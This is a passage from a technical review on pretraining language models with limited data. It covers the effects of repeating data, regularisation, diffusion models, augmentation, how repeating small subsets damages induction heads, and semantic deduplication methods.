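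The Stanford group also tested their methods by further training a 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. One model trained for several epochs averaged 35.8 per cent on three mathematics tests, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6 per cent. A single model given all 73 billion available tokens scored 39.2 per cent. Weight decay did not help, so its benefit for models trained from scratch may not extend to short periods of further training.

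### Diffusion models and well-regularised baselines

A masked diffusion model learns to fill gaps in a text instead of predicting the next token. For each passage, the training program hides a randomly chosen share of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over several rounds. Because the hidden tokens differ each time a passage is used in training, the model rarely repeats the same prediction task.

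Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 ordinary autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. The diffusion models had still not overfitted, but they needed far more compute to overtake the ordinary ones. Prabhudesai and colleagues attributed the advantage to the many orders in which a diffusion model learns to predict tokens. As evidence, they trained ordinary models on passages whose tokens they had rearranged in up to 16 fixed orders. Loss fell as they added orders, and with 16 it came close to that of the diffusion models.

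Both types of model in this comparison had a weight decay of only 0.1. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens of web text and then trained both types with the strong weight decay that worked best for ordinary models.

| Model and weight decay | Loss, 140 million parameters | Loss, 257 million | Loss, 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
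| Ordinary, strong | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

Strong weight decay improved both types of model and removed the diffusion models' lead. The original result is therefore mainly evidence that the ordinary models lacked protection against overfitting. The last two rows do not show that diffusion is worse, because a diffusion model's reported loss is an upper limit on its true loss, and Xu and colleagues tuned the other settings only for the ordinary models.

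Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, found that randomly hiding tokens accounted for nearly all of the benefit of diffusion training on repeated text. They trained models with about 600 million parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six standard tests. An ordinary model, which predicts the next token, scored 46.8 per cent, and a diffusion model scored 48.1. An ordinary model trained on text with randomly hidden tokens scored 48.0. Ordinary models did better still with weight decay of 0.5 (50.0 per cent) or with 10 per cent dropout in the layers that process each token separately (51.3 per cent).

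Hiding tokens does not always help ordinary models. Prabhudesai and colleagues tried it without success, possibly because they trained their models on far less text. In Gao and colleagues' runs, hiding 30 per cent of the tokens stopped overfitting, but hiding 10 per cent did not.

### Altering the text on each pass

Xu and colleagues kept the ordinary model and added a second training task. At each step, the model predicts the next tokens of both the original passage and a copy with up to half of its tokens hidden, and the loss on the copy has 0.4 times the weight of the loss on the original. A model can lower its training loss by recognising a passage from some odd detail and recalling what follows. Hiding tokens at random makes such details unreliable, so the model has to depend more on patterns that also hold in other text.

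This extra task improved models that already had strong weight decay and dropout. The gain rose from about 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion, and the method won for every size and every random starting point they tried. To convert it into text, Xu and colleagues fitted a new formula for tuned models:

$$L = E + Q^{\alpha/\rho}, \qquad Q = A\,N^{-\rho} + B\,U^{-\rho/(1+\alpha)}$$

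The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for model size and text, so it predicts that a smaller corpus raises every model's loss by the same amount. In these experiments the increase was greater for larger models, and the new formula allows for this by summing the two terms, as Q, before applying the outer exponent. The constant ρ sets how sharply the limit on loss shifts from model size to text. When the researchers fitted both formulas to corpora of up to 300 million tokens and predicted the loss at 400 million, the typical error was 0.006 for the new formula and 0.031 for Chinchilla's. By the new formula, the extra task was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The task nearly doubles the compute per step, so it suits only teams that are short of text.

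Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared a wider range of changes to the training text. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens, altered the passages in a new way each time, and always tested on unaltered text.

| Change during training | Lowest held-out loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
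| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Present half of the passages backwards | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move the middle of half of the passages to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Predict a token one to five places ahead, usually the next | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 15% of tokens and predict ahead | 3.995 | 44 |
| Replace 5% of tokens, present half backwards and predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

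Random replacement probably worked better than hiding because the model has to identify which tokens are wrong. Predicting further ahead helped only when the next token remained the usual target. When all five distances were equally likely, the lowest loss was 4.016, no better than in the unaltered run. Moving the middle of a passage lowered the minimum loss slightly but did not let the model train for longer, and by epoch 40 its loss had risen above that of the unaltered run.

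Combining changes to training can also hurt performance. Predicting several tokens ahead depends on a reliable context, and replacing 15 per cent of the tokens damages that context. With 5 per cent replaced, the two methods worked well together and alongside backwards passages.

The best combination lowered perplexity by about 19 per cent, but stronger weight decay may give much of the same gain. Chen and colleagues set weight decay at 0.033, while Xu and colleagues found 0.8 best for a model of similar size on 100 million tokens. Xu and colleagues saw much smaller gains on top of strong weight decay, and their results are a better guide to what these changes add to a good training recipe.

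### Cutting the same text into different tokens

A repeated passage can also be split into different tokens each time the model sees it, even though the text is the same. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order. Suppose the merges that build "lower" are l + o, lo + w, e + r and low + er. BPE-dropout skips each merge with a small probability. If it skips the last one, the model receives "low" and "er". If it skips e + r, the model receives "low", "e" and "r".

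Chai and Xiong trained models with 45 million parameters on about 100 million tokens of web text, with and without BPE-dropout at a rate of 5 per cent. They ran each configuration three times and tested on text tokenized in the standard way. BPE-dropout raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte after one epoch and 0.010 after four, but lowered it by 0.022 after eight and 0.154 after sixteen.

BPE-dropout's large gain at sixteen epochs comes mostly from limiting the harm done by repetition. Between four and sixteen epochs, loss rose by 0.218 bits per byte with standard tokens and by 0.054 with BPE-dropout. Sixteen epochs with BPE-dropout still gave a loss about 0.064 higher than four epochs with standard tokens. These runs used no weight decay, so they do not show whether BPE-dropout would improve a well-regularised recipe. BPE-dropout also increases the number of tokens by up to 5 per cent.

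The results suggest that training on several tokenisations of one text has an effect between that of repeating exact copies and that of adding new text. Learning from the varied tokenisations must largely carry over to the standard one, or the models would have done much worse on the standard test text. The higher loss after one epoch fits the idea that varied tokenisations split the evidence about a word among more tokens, some of which rarely appear in the test. After many epochs the variation helps, because the model no longer sees the same token sequence every time, which makes the text harder to memorise.

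Chai and Xiong also switched BPE-dropout off halfway through some runs. In the sixteen-epoch runs, loss first fell from 1.232 to 1.225 bits per byte, then climbed to 1.364 as the standard form kept repeating. The models had already seen every passage about eight times, mostly in slightly different tokens, yet they could still memorise more from the standard form. The experiment is limited evidence about carry-over between particular tokens, because a 5 per cent dropout rate leaves most of each passage in its standard form.

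## Repeating a small part of the data many times

In a deduplicated corpus, most text occurs once, but a small part still recurs many times, often as altered copies or as passages inside different documents. Training on a whole corpus four times usually does a model little harm, but repeating a small part of it a hundred times can do far more harm than the loss of the training steps spent on the copies.

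### A peak of damage at a middling repeat count

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured this effect in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, 90 billion tokens came from text that appeared once, and the other 10 billion were copies of a small random subset. They kept this share fixed and varied the size of the subset, using, for example, 1 billion different tokens 10 times each, 100 million tokens 100 times or 10 million tokens 1,000 times. They then measured loss on held-out text.

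Repeating a large subset a few times or a tiny one thousands of times did little harm, but the loss rose sharply between these extremes. A model with 800 million parameters did worst with about 100 repeats of 100 million tokens, when its loss was nearly as high as that of a model with 340 million parameters trained without repetition. The paper's abstract gives the smaller model's size as a rounder 400 million parameters, half that of the larger model.

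The most harmful number of repeats fell as models grew. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a model with 1 billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. With 122 repeats, harm appeared only above 100 million parameters and was greatest at around 1 billion. Hernandez and colleagues estimated that both ends of the harmful range fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of model size. If that trend continues to 200 billion parameters, the harmful range starts at two repeats. They expected less damage in practice, because developers train such models on far more than 100 billion tokens and training past the peak reduces the damage.

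The peak is a form of double descent, which Morris and colleagues saw as they enlarged the training set. Hernandez and colleagues saw it within single runs when copies made up 90 per cent of the training tokens. For subsets repeated 100 to 10,000 times, held-out loss fell early in training, rose and then fell again. When copies made up half of the tokens, the rise flattened into a long plateau. The damage peaked where the training loss on the repeated subset approached zero, which means the model had just finished memorising it. A developer can therefore look for harmful repetition by tracking the training loss on text known to recur.

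### The trade between memorising and generalising

Hernandez and colleagues explain the damage with a rough calculation. Training lowers the average loss over all training tokens, copies included. A model with 800 million parameters typically has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one with 400 million has about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its training text perfectly but becomes as bad as the smaller model on everything else. Its average training loss is then

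0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is slightly below 2.0. By the measure that training optimises, the exchange is worthwhile, even though it makes the model much worse at predicting new text. If copies make up only 3 per cent of the tokens, the loss on the rest can rise only to 2.06 before the exchange stops paying. The measured damage at 3 per cent was indeed much smaller, equal at most to a 15 per cent cut in model size.

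On this account, repetition does the most damage when the subset is medium-sized, because the model can memorise it and doing so uses up much of its capacity. A tiny subset takes up little capacity, and the model can't memorise a very large one from a few repeats.

The capacity part of this explanation looks too weak. At a loss of 2.0, storing 100 million tokens exactly takes about 290 million bits. That would occupy 80 million parameters, a tenth of the model, at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, and less than a fifth of the model at 2 bits per parameter. But the model with 800 million parameters lost the equivalent of more than half its parameters. The calculation also shows only that such an exchange would lower the training loss, not that training makes the exchange.

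### Damage to induction heads

Repetition did the most harm to the ability to copy from earlier in the same text. Transformers, the usual design for language models, process text in layers. Attention heads in each layer let every position in the text collect information from earlier positions. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that records the previous token at each position. The induction head uses this record to find the positions right after earlier occurrences of the current token, and raises the probability of the tokens there. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head makes "Dursley" more likely.

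Models can copy names they have never seen in training, so copying is a clear case of generalisation. Hernandez and colleagues tested it in two ways. In the copying test, they measured the loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* written 11 times in a row. A model that can copy should have a lower loss on the later copies. When 3 per cent of the training data was repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied only as well as a model a third of their size, although their ordinary held-out loss matched that of a model at most 15 per cent smaller. In small two-layer models trained on data that was half repeated text, the loss did not fall from one copy of the paragraph to the next. The same happened with an excerpt of only 125 characters, so the length of the text was not the cause.

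The prefix-matching test uses repeated sequences of random tokens to measure how strongly a model's attention heads focus on the tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token. When 3 per cent of the training data was repeated the most harmful number of times, the score fell on average as much as it would in a model 32 per cent smaller, though the paper also gives a factor of two for this setting. When copies made up more than about a fifth of the training tokens, prefix matching was no longer harmed more than the model's overall performance.

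The failures could be large on single words. At the last three mentions of the Potters, a one-layer model trained without repetition assigned "ters" a probability above 97 per cent after "Pot", while the model trained on repeated data assigned it less than 4 per cent.

A plausible reason is that a model that has memorised a passage can predict it without looking back, so training on the repeated text does little to teach it to copy. The evidence for this is indirect. Copying, prefix matching and held-out loss all got worse at about the same repeat counts, but the researchers found no clear sign of a weaker induction head or of interference from other heads when they looked inside a two-layer model.

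Some of the damage remained after further training on different text. Hernandez and colleagues took a model trained on data that was 90 per cent repeated text, at the most harmful number of repeats, and trained it further on Python code. It soon forgot the repeated passages but still did worse on Python than a model trained from scratch on the code.

### The same test with matched training budgets

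Hernandez and colleagues ran their experiments before the Chinchilla results and trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so smaller models saw more tokens per parameter. The model with 800 million parameters trained on 125 tokens per parameter, and the one with 1.5 million trained on about 67,000. Differences between small and large models could therefore come partly from how long each had trained for its size. Chudnovsky and colleagues criticise the design on these grounds and describe the larger models as undertrained. But by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 100 billion tokens suits a model with 5 billion parameters, so even a model with 1 billion was overtrained.

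In their own experiments, Chudnovsky and colleagues scaled the amount of training text with the size of the model. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu with duplicates removed, using 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. As before, 10 per cent of the tokens were copies. They repeated whole documents up to 20,000 times and shuffled the copies into the other text.

The loss again peaked at an intermediate repeat count. The highest loss in each series was 1.0 to 4.2 per cent above that of a model trained without repetition, with a median of 3.1 per cent. The loss only partly recovered at very high counts. The peak was typically 1.8 per cent above the higher of the two ends of the curve, and in some series the loss hardly fell after the peak.

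Chudnovsky and colleagues express the damage as wasted compute using the compute-equivalent loss, which is 1 minus the compute-equivalent gain. The table gives the worst case for each model at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Parameters outside the embeddings | Worst compute-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 4.9 million | 0.19 |
| 48 million | 9.2 million | 0.19 |
| 63 million | 14.3 million | 0.21 |
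| 93 million | 25.1 million | 0.21 |
| 153 million | 56.0 million | 0.26 |
| 344 million | 169.3 million | 0.33 |

The largest model had 344 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 6.88 billion tokens, of which 688 million were copies. Its loss peaked at about 155 repeats, so the copies came from only 688 / 155 = 4.4 million different tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of the distinct text in its training data. At that peak, the model was equivalent to one trained on clean data with 67 per cent of the compute. By the 20-token rule, that clean model would have 282 million parameters and train on 5.6 billion tokens, both about 18 per cent lower. If the copies had taught the model nothing, it would have done about as well as one trained on 10 per cent less text, so the rest of the damage came from the copies making the model worse.

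This result is even harder to explain by storage. At Morris and colleagues' rate, storing the 4.4 million tokens at about 4.3 bits each would take up only about 5 million parameters, or 1.5 per cent of the model.

### How far the newer results reach

The headline figure of 0.33 comes from a small rise in the largest model's loss, from about 2.93 to 3.01 on the fitted curve, or less than 3 per cent. The compute-equivalent loss is higher for larger models because the loss curve is flatter at larger budgets. For the smallest model, the curve implies a larger rise of about 3.5 per cent, but a compute-equivalent loss of only 0.19.

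The curve has three constants fitted to six clean runs, and it matches those runs to within about 0.015. An error of that size in the largest model's loss could put its compute-equivalent loss anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.38. Chudnovsky and colleagues trained each combination of size, length and repeat count only once, so the chance variation between runs is unknown. They treat the peak as solid and the exact percentages as estimates.

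The other main finding is a trend in the worst repeat count, which fell almost in inverse proportion to model size:

$$R_{\text{peak}} = 2.31 \times 10^{10}\, N^{-0.96}$$

The worst repeat count was about 1,400 for the smallest model and 155 for the largest, while the number of different repeated tokens at that count grew from about 50,000 to 4.4 million. The formula can't hold for very large models, because at about 60 billion parameters it gives a worst count of one, which means no repetition.

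Part of the slope probably comes from how the researchers counted parameters. The models had a vocabulary of 151,670 tokens, and in the smallest model, the embeddings and the matching output layer held 86 per cent of the parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the total number of parameters grew tenfold, but the number outside these layers grew 34-fold. If N counts only the parameters outside these layers, the worst repeat count falls as N to the power −0.62, close to the square-root trend that Hernandez and colleagues found. The 20-token rule also gave the small models many more tokens per parameter outside these layers, 138 for the smallest against 41 for the largest, so the experiment did not fully separate the effect of size from that of training length.

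Chudnovsky and colleagues tested only one corpus, one family of models and one share of repeated text. They used a weight decay of 0.01, far below the settings that reduced the harm from repeating a whole corpus, and Hernandez and colleagues did not test regularisation. It is not known how much strong weight decay would reduce the peak.

### Why copies hurt most in the middle

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduce the peak in a linear regression, which is simple enough to solve on paper. The model has to predict a weighted sum of inputs but receives only some of them, so the effect of the missing inputs acts like random error. The model fits its weights by least squares, choosing those that give the smallest total squared error.

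These errors largely cancel out across different examples, but copies of one example share the same hidden inputs, so their errors add up. The expected squared error on new examples is

$$s\left[1 + \operatorname{tr}\left(G^{-1}\,(C_u + r^2 C_d)\,G^{-1}\right)\right], \qquad G = C_u + r\,C_d$$

Here s is the part of the answer's variance that comes from the hidden inputs. The matrix C_u summarises the visible inputs of the examples that appear once, and C_d summarises those of the examples that appear r times. The trace, tr, adds up the error over all the learner's weights. Repeating an example r times multiplies its contribution to the evidence in G by r, but its contribution to the error in the middle term by r².

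The simplest case is a learner that estimates a single average. With n examples seen once and d examples seen r times each, the trace becomes

$$\frac{n + r^2 d}{(n + r d)^2}$$

Suppose the data has 9,000 unique examples and 1,000 rows of copies, so copies make up 10 per cent of the rows, as in the language models. The table compares this case with a learner that has 100 weights to fit. The values in the last column are approximate.

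| Copies of each repeated example | Different repeated examples | Extra error, one average | Extra error, 100 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0011 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0101 | 0.019 |

When the learner estimates a single average, the damage keeps growing as the copies are concentrated on fewer examples. When it estimates 100 weights, the damage rises and then falls, because each repeated example can distort the weights in only one of 100 directions. The distortion in that direction is also limited, since further copies change nothing once the learner fits the example exactly. With one example copied 1,000 times, the distortion is close to that limit and the 99 other directions are unaffected. With only 10 copies each, no repeated example has enough influence to override the unique ones. The damage is greatest between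 these extremes, where enough examples are repeated to distort many directions and each has enough copies to dominate its direction.

The recovery therefore depends on keeping the share of copies fixed. If the set of repeated examples stays the same while r grows, the error rises and then levels off, but never falls. Chudnovsky and colleagues describe a fall in that case too, but their formula does not produce one.

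The regression model shows that a peak can arise without anything special to language models, but it does not correctly predict where the peak occurs in them. In the calculation above, the worst count is roughly the number of unique examples divided by the number of weights, which is 90 here. If language models followed this rule, the worst count would stay constant when text and model grow together, and rise 16-fold when the same model trains for 16 times as long. Instead, it fell as both grew, and it barely changed between 5 and 80 tokens per parameter.

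### Smaller repeat counts

Most passages left in a cleaned corpus recur a few times rather than hundreds. Chai and Xiong studied this range with models of 45 million parameters, drawing part of the training text from a subset that the model saw up to 32 times. They tried nine combinations of share and repeat count on web pages, program code and books, with three runs each. Every combination gave a higher loss than fresh text on all three sources. Their fit for the excess loss is

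$$\Delta L \propto f^{1.63}\, z_{\text{sub}}^{0.53}$$

where f is the share of training tokens drawn from the repeated subset and z_sub is the ratio z from the whole-corpus experiments, calculated for the subset alone. The whole-corpus formula, scaled down by f, overestimated the cost about fourfold.

Because z_sub itself depends on f, the formula implies that the excess loss grows as f^1.1 at a fixed repeat count. At a fixed share f, it grows nearly in proportion to the repeat count, so doubling either the share or the repeat count roughly doubles the excess loss. In separate runs on web text, Chai and Xiong found that the excess stayed within 0.01 bits per byte, or about 1 per cent of the loss, up to about 2.7 × f^−0.87 repeats. This limit is about 20 repeats when copies make up a tenth of the training tokens and 5 when they make up half. The proportional rule must fail at higher counts,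 since Hernandez and colleagues and Chudnovsky and colleagues both found that the damage eventually shrinks.

Concentrating the same number of extra copies in a smaller part of the data also raises the loss. Chai and Xiong compared a run in which half of the tokens came from text seen twice with one in which a third came from text seen four times. Both runs had the same number of tokens and the same amount of distinct text. The loss of the more concentrated version was only 0.004 bits per byte higher, but it was higher in all 18 paired comparisons. This fits the regression model, in which error grows with the square of the number of copies.

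### Scarce text repeated on purpose

These experiments repeat a random part of the corpus and test on general text. But a developer who repeats German text in a mostly English corpus, or mathematics in a mostly general one, wants the model to do better on that kind of text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 such experiments at Apple. In the main series, they mixed 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German with English text that never repeated. The number of repeats that gave the lowest loss on held-out German grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20.

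Sedova and colleagues contrast this with the rule of four epochs for a whole corpus and credit the fresh English text with preventing overfitting. But the two figures measure different things. Four epochs is roughly how long repeated text stays nearly as good as new text, while 15 to 20 epochs gives the lowest loss when no more German text exists. Measured by lowest loss, Chai and Xiong's models also gained from more than four passes over a whole corpus, up to about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters. The English text may well help, but these figures don't show how much.

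When a quality filter leaves too little text, relaxing the filter can work better than repeating what remains. Sedova and colleagues sorted web pages by quality and trained on a mix of ordinary pages and the best 1 per cent, which held only 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, the lowest loss on high-quality text was 2.80. It was 2.33 when they repeated pages from the next 9 per cent instead.

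Larger models again need fewer repeats. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) repeated 100 million tokens of specialised text that made up 80 per cent of training. On a mathematical corpus, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 repeats than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 repeats gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16, with half as much training. A developer who chose the count using the small model would have trained the larger one twice as much and got a much worse result.

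### When repeating a small subset speeds learning

In some tasks, heavy repetition of a small subset helps. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained small transformers of 22 to 35 million parameters on three mathematical problems. The models had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million, multiply two such numbers and give the remainder after division by 67, and calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix (numbers that describe how it stretches space). A program generated the examples, so the researchers could fully control repetition.

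The researchers scored each model on greatest common divisors by how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 it could identify. Models trained on 600 million examples, drawn evenly from 100 million different ones, identified 27 on average. The researchers then picked 50,000 examples at random and drew a quarter of all training examples from this set, so each of the 50,000 appeared about 3,000 times and every other example about 4.5 times. The average score rose to 69.

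The models learned multiplication only when some training examples were repeated. None of 30 models trained only on new examples did better than chance. When a quarter of the training examples came from a fixed set of 2.5 million, each seen about 60 times, 58 per cent of the models reached 99 per cent accuracy. Repetition helped less with computing eigenvalues. Only 9 of 105 models trained with a repeated set reached 60 per cent accuracy, but none of those trained without one learned anything.

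Randomly chosen examples worked about as well as sets selected to be easy or informative. Replacing the repeated set with a new one after every 10 to 100 repeats did not change the result either, so the benefit does not depend on storing particular examples throughout training. Each batch of 64 examples had to mix repeated and new ones. When the researchers put them in separate batches, the models failed to learn.

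Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, offer a mechanism. In their simplified task, a model must find the one relevant input in a long sequence and also learn what to do with it. Neither skill is much use without the other, so at first the loss hardly moves. If one particular value often appears in the relevant place, the model quickly learns how to handle that value, which gives it a reason to attend to the right place, and it then learns the other values faster. In their mathematical analysis, repetition shortens the slow phase by a factor of

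$$\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}$$

where p is the share of examples with the repeated value and d is the number of components in each input. With d = 64 and p = 0.25, the slow phase is about half as long. The gain is temporary. Later learning is slower than without repetition, and more realistic models can overfit the repeated value.

Mathematical tasks of this kind differ from ordinary text in two ways that probably explain the opposite results. First, two numbers fully determine their greatest common divisor, so the examples contain no hidden error for repetition to amplify. In the regression model, this means s is zero and repetition does no harm. The next word of a text is never fully predictable, and every passage has peculiarities that a model can wrongly learn as general patterns. Second, training on new examples alone had failed or stalled for the mathematical models, so anything that got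 them past the slow phase produced a large gain. A language model trained on fresh text improves steadily, so repetition has no such obstacle to remove.

Charton and Kempe suggest that accidental repetition on the web may already help language models in this way, but they did not test a language model. Average loss on ordinary text does not support this idea. In Chai and Xiong's single runs on five kinds of text, no mixture of repeated and fresh tokens beat fresh text by more than 0.0023 bits per byte, about the difference between two identical runs. Average loss could still hide faster learning of a skill that few tokens depend on, such as arithmetic.

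## Texts that share a meaning but not their words

MinHash and suffix arrays find copies by their wording, so they miss a translation, a paraphrase or two shops' separate descriptions of the same shoe. Such texts waste training only if a model that has learned from one learns little from the other. Some researchers remove texts that are close in meaning and find that models perform almost as well. Others use a language model to rewrite web pages, which creates texts close in meaning, and find that training on the originals and rewrites together improves models.

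### Clustering and pruning by meaning

*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues at Meta, 2023) proposed a method that many data pipelines still follow. A program runs each document through a small existing model and keeps the list of numbers that the model's last layer produces for the final token. Documents with similar lists probably have similar content. The program compares two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

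Comparing every pair would take too long, so the program first groups the documents with k-means and compares only documents in the same group. K-means assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, then moves each centre to the average of its members. For a collection of 440 million captioned images, this grouping cuts the number of comparisons from about 2 × 10^17 to a few trillion. Two items whose similarity is above a chosen threshold count as semantic duplicates, and the program keeps one from each set.

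The method worked best on images. At a similarity of 0.97, half of the images had at least one duplicate, and one group held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. Removing 37 per cent of the collection did not lower the trained model's accuracy on a standard image recognition test, and removing half lowered it by less than half a percentage point.

The gain on text was smaller. Abbas and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on C4. A model trained on the 80 per cent of C4 left by the new method performed as well as one trained on the 96 per cent left by MinHash. When they trained for more than one pass on heavily pruned text, they reached the same perplexity as a single pass over the full text with 10 to 15 per cent less compute.

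These results are weak evidence about true paraphrases. At strict thresholds, the program mostly removed pages built from one template with a place or name changed. At looser thresholds, it also removed Nike shoe advertisements that shared no template. Both are poor training text whether or not they are duplicates.

Developers now commonly run this step after a search for matching wording. *CuraWeb* (2026), a paper on a web-text pipeline, reports groups of hundreds of thousands of documents in which up to 99.96 per cent were still duplicates after a wording-based search. The pipeline replaces the usual fixed similarity threshold, such as 0.95, with a weighted vote on pairs that score between 0.90 and 1.00, to avoid deleting useful technical pages. NVIDIA's documentation for its deduplication tool advises against computing embeddings with general text-predicting models such as OPT, the kind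 that Abbas and colleagues used, and recommends models trained to compare sentences.

### Repeating selected text or adding new text

*D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of pruning. After removing semantic duplicates, it groups the remaining documents again and discards those closest to the centre of each group, which are the most typical. Results were clearly worse without the regrouping, because clusters of near-identical pages otherwise take up many of the centres.

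The selection kept a quarter of the documents in web text that had already been deduplicated with MinHash. A model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of the selected text, needed about 20 per cent fewer training steps to reach the same perplexity as a model trained on randomly chosen text. The selection used about 890 hours of GPU time and saved about 4,300.

In a further experiment, Tirumala and colleagues tested what to do when text runs out. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters for 40 billion tokens, using a source of the same size. Three runs used the whole source once, and three used half of it twice.

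| Training text | Perplexity on text from outside web crawls | Perplexity on instructions with answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 billion random tokens, once | 16.27 | 14.19 |
| 20 billion random tokens, twice | 16.39 | 14.37 |
| 20 billion selected tokens, twice | 16.10 | 13.85 |

Repeating random text was slightly worse than using new text, in line with the experiments on whole-corpus repetition. Repeating selected text was slightly better than using all of the text once, so training on the selected half a second time helped more than training on the discarded half, at least on these two measures.

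The selection always raised perplexity on held-out web pages. Tirumala and colleagues found that many of these pages lay very close to pages in the training text, and that perplexity on them poorly predicted scores on language tasks. Selection by meaning thus improved the models mainly by changing the mix of text. D4 removes typical documents along with duplicates, so its gain does not measure the harm from duplicates alone.

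### Training signals from translated text

To test directly whether a text with the same meaning acts as a repeat, one can ask whether it would change the model in the same way. The gradient of a document is a list with one number per parameter, giving the direction and rate at which the loss on that document changes as the parameter changes. If g(x) is the gradient of document x and the program takes a small step of size η to lower the loss on x, the loss on another document x′ changes by about

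$$-\eta\; g(x)\cdot g(x')$$

When the two gradients point the same way, learning from x also lowers the loss on x′. When they are perpendicular, nothing carries over.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, altered each of 1,000 educational web pages in six ways that leave most of its meaning intact. Three were translations into Chinese, French and German. The others replaced about 5 per cent of the characters, deleted about 5 per cent of the words, or put every other letter in capitals. For a range of models, they compared the cosine similarity between the gradients of each page and its altered version with the similarity between the gradients of unrelated English pages.

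In weaker models, several kinds of altered page were no more similar to the original than an unrelated English page was, and sometimes less. Language and capitalization affected similarity more than content did. In more capable models, the altered versions were consistently more similar to the original than unrelated pages were. The same change occurred as a single model trained, and larger models reached a given level in fewer training steps.

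Kazdan and colleagues conclude that, for capable models, semantic duplicates increasingly act like exact ones. Their experiment shows a shift in that direction but not its size. An exact copy has a gradient similarity of 1, while the test checks only whether a translation is more similar to the original than unrelated text is. If translations scored 0.3 and unrelated pages 0.1, the two groups could be easy to tell apart even though most of each translation's effect on the model differed from the original's.

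They also tested no paraphrases in the same language. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) suggests the results may extend to paraphrases. It compares the numbers a model calculates internally while reading different sentences, and finds that those for an English sentence are only slightly more similar to those for its translations than to those for an English paraphrase. But similar internal numbers do not guarantee similar gradients.

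### Similar documents in a growing corpus

A large corpus probably contains more pages that say the same thing than a small one. To measure the increase, Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for about 190 million documents from FineWeb-Edu, after near-duplicate wording was removed. They drew random samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and, for each document, found the most similar other document in the same sample.

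If meanings were spread evenly, the average gap between a document and its nearest neighbour (1 minus their similarity) would follow a power law, shrinking by the same factor with every tenfold increase in sample size. In the samples, the gap followed such a law up to about a million documents but shrank much faster above 10 million. In a corpus of 44 million web pages rewritten by a language model, the gap departed from the power law at a sample size about a tenth as large.

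Part of the departure may come from the sampling. Suppose a document has exactly one semantic duplicate among the 190 million. A random sample of 1 million that includes the document has about one chance in 190 of also including its duplicate, while a sample of 100 million would include it more than half the time. The gap would then fall sharply as the sample approached the size of the whole corpus. The synthetic corpus is less than a quarter as large, so for this reason alone the fall should come at a sample about four times smaller. The rest of the tenfold difference fits the suspicion that one model's rewrites resemble each other more than pages by many people do.

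### Counting effective documents

Kazdan and colleagues combine the two findings in a formula. It treats a training run as n documents drawn at random from K equally common meanings. The gradient of each document has a part shared by all text, a part that depends on the meaning and a part that depends on the wording. Once the shared part is removed, ρ is the fraction of the remaining variation that comes from meaning. Two documents with the same meaning then have a gradient similarity of about ρ, and unrelated documents about zero. Shilov and colleagues use the same letter for an unrelated value for altered copies.

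Averaging n unrelated gradients reduces their variation σ² to σ²/n. But each document has, on average, (n − 1)/K others with the same meaning, and each of them adds ρ times σ² that averaging does not remove. The variation left after averaging is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \rho\,\frac{n-1}{K}\right)$$

which is what an average over a smaller number of unrelated documents would leave. That number is the effective sample size:

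$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

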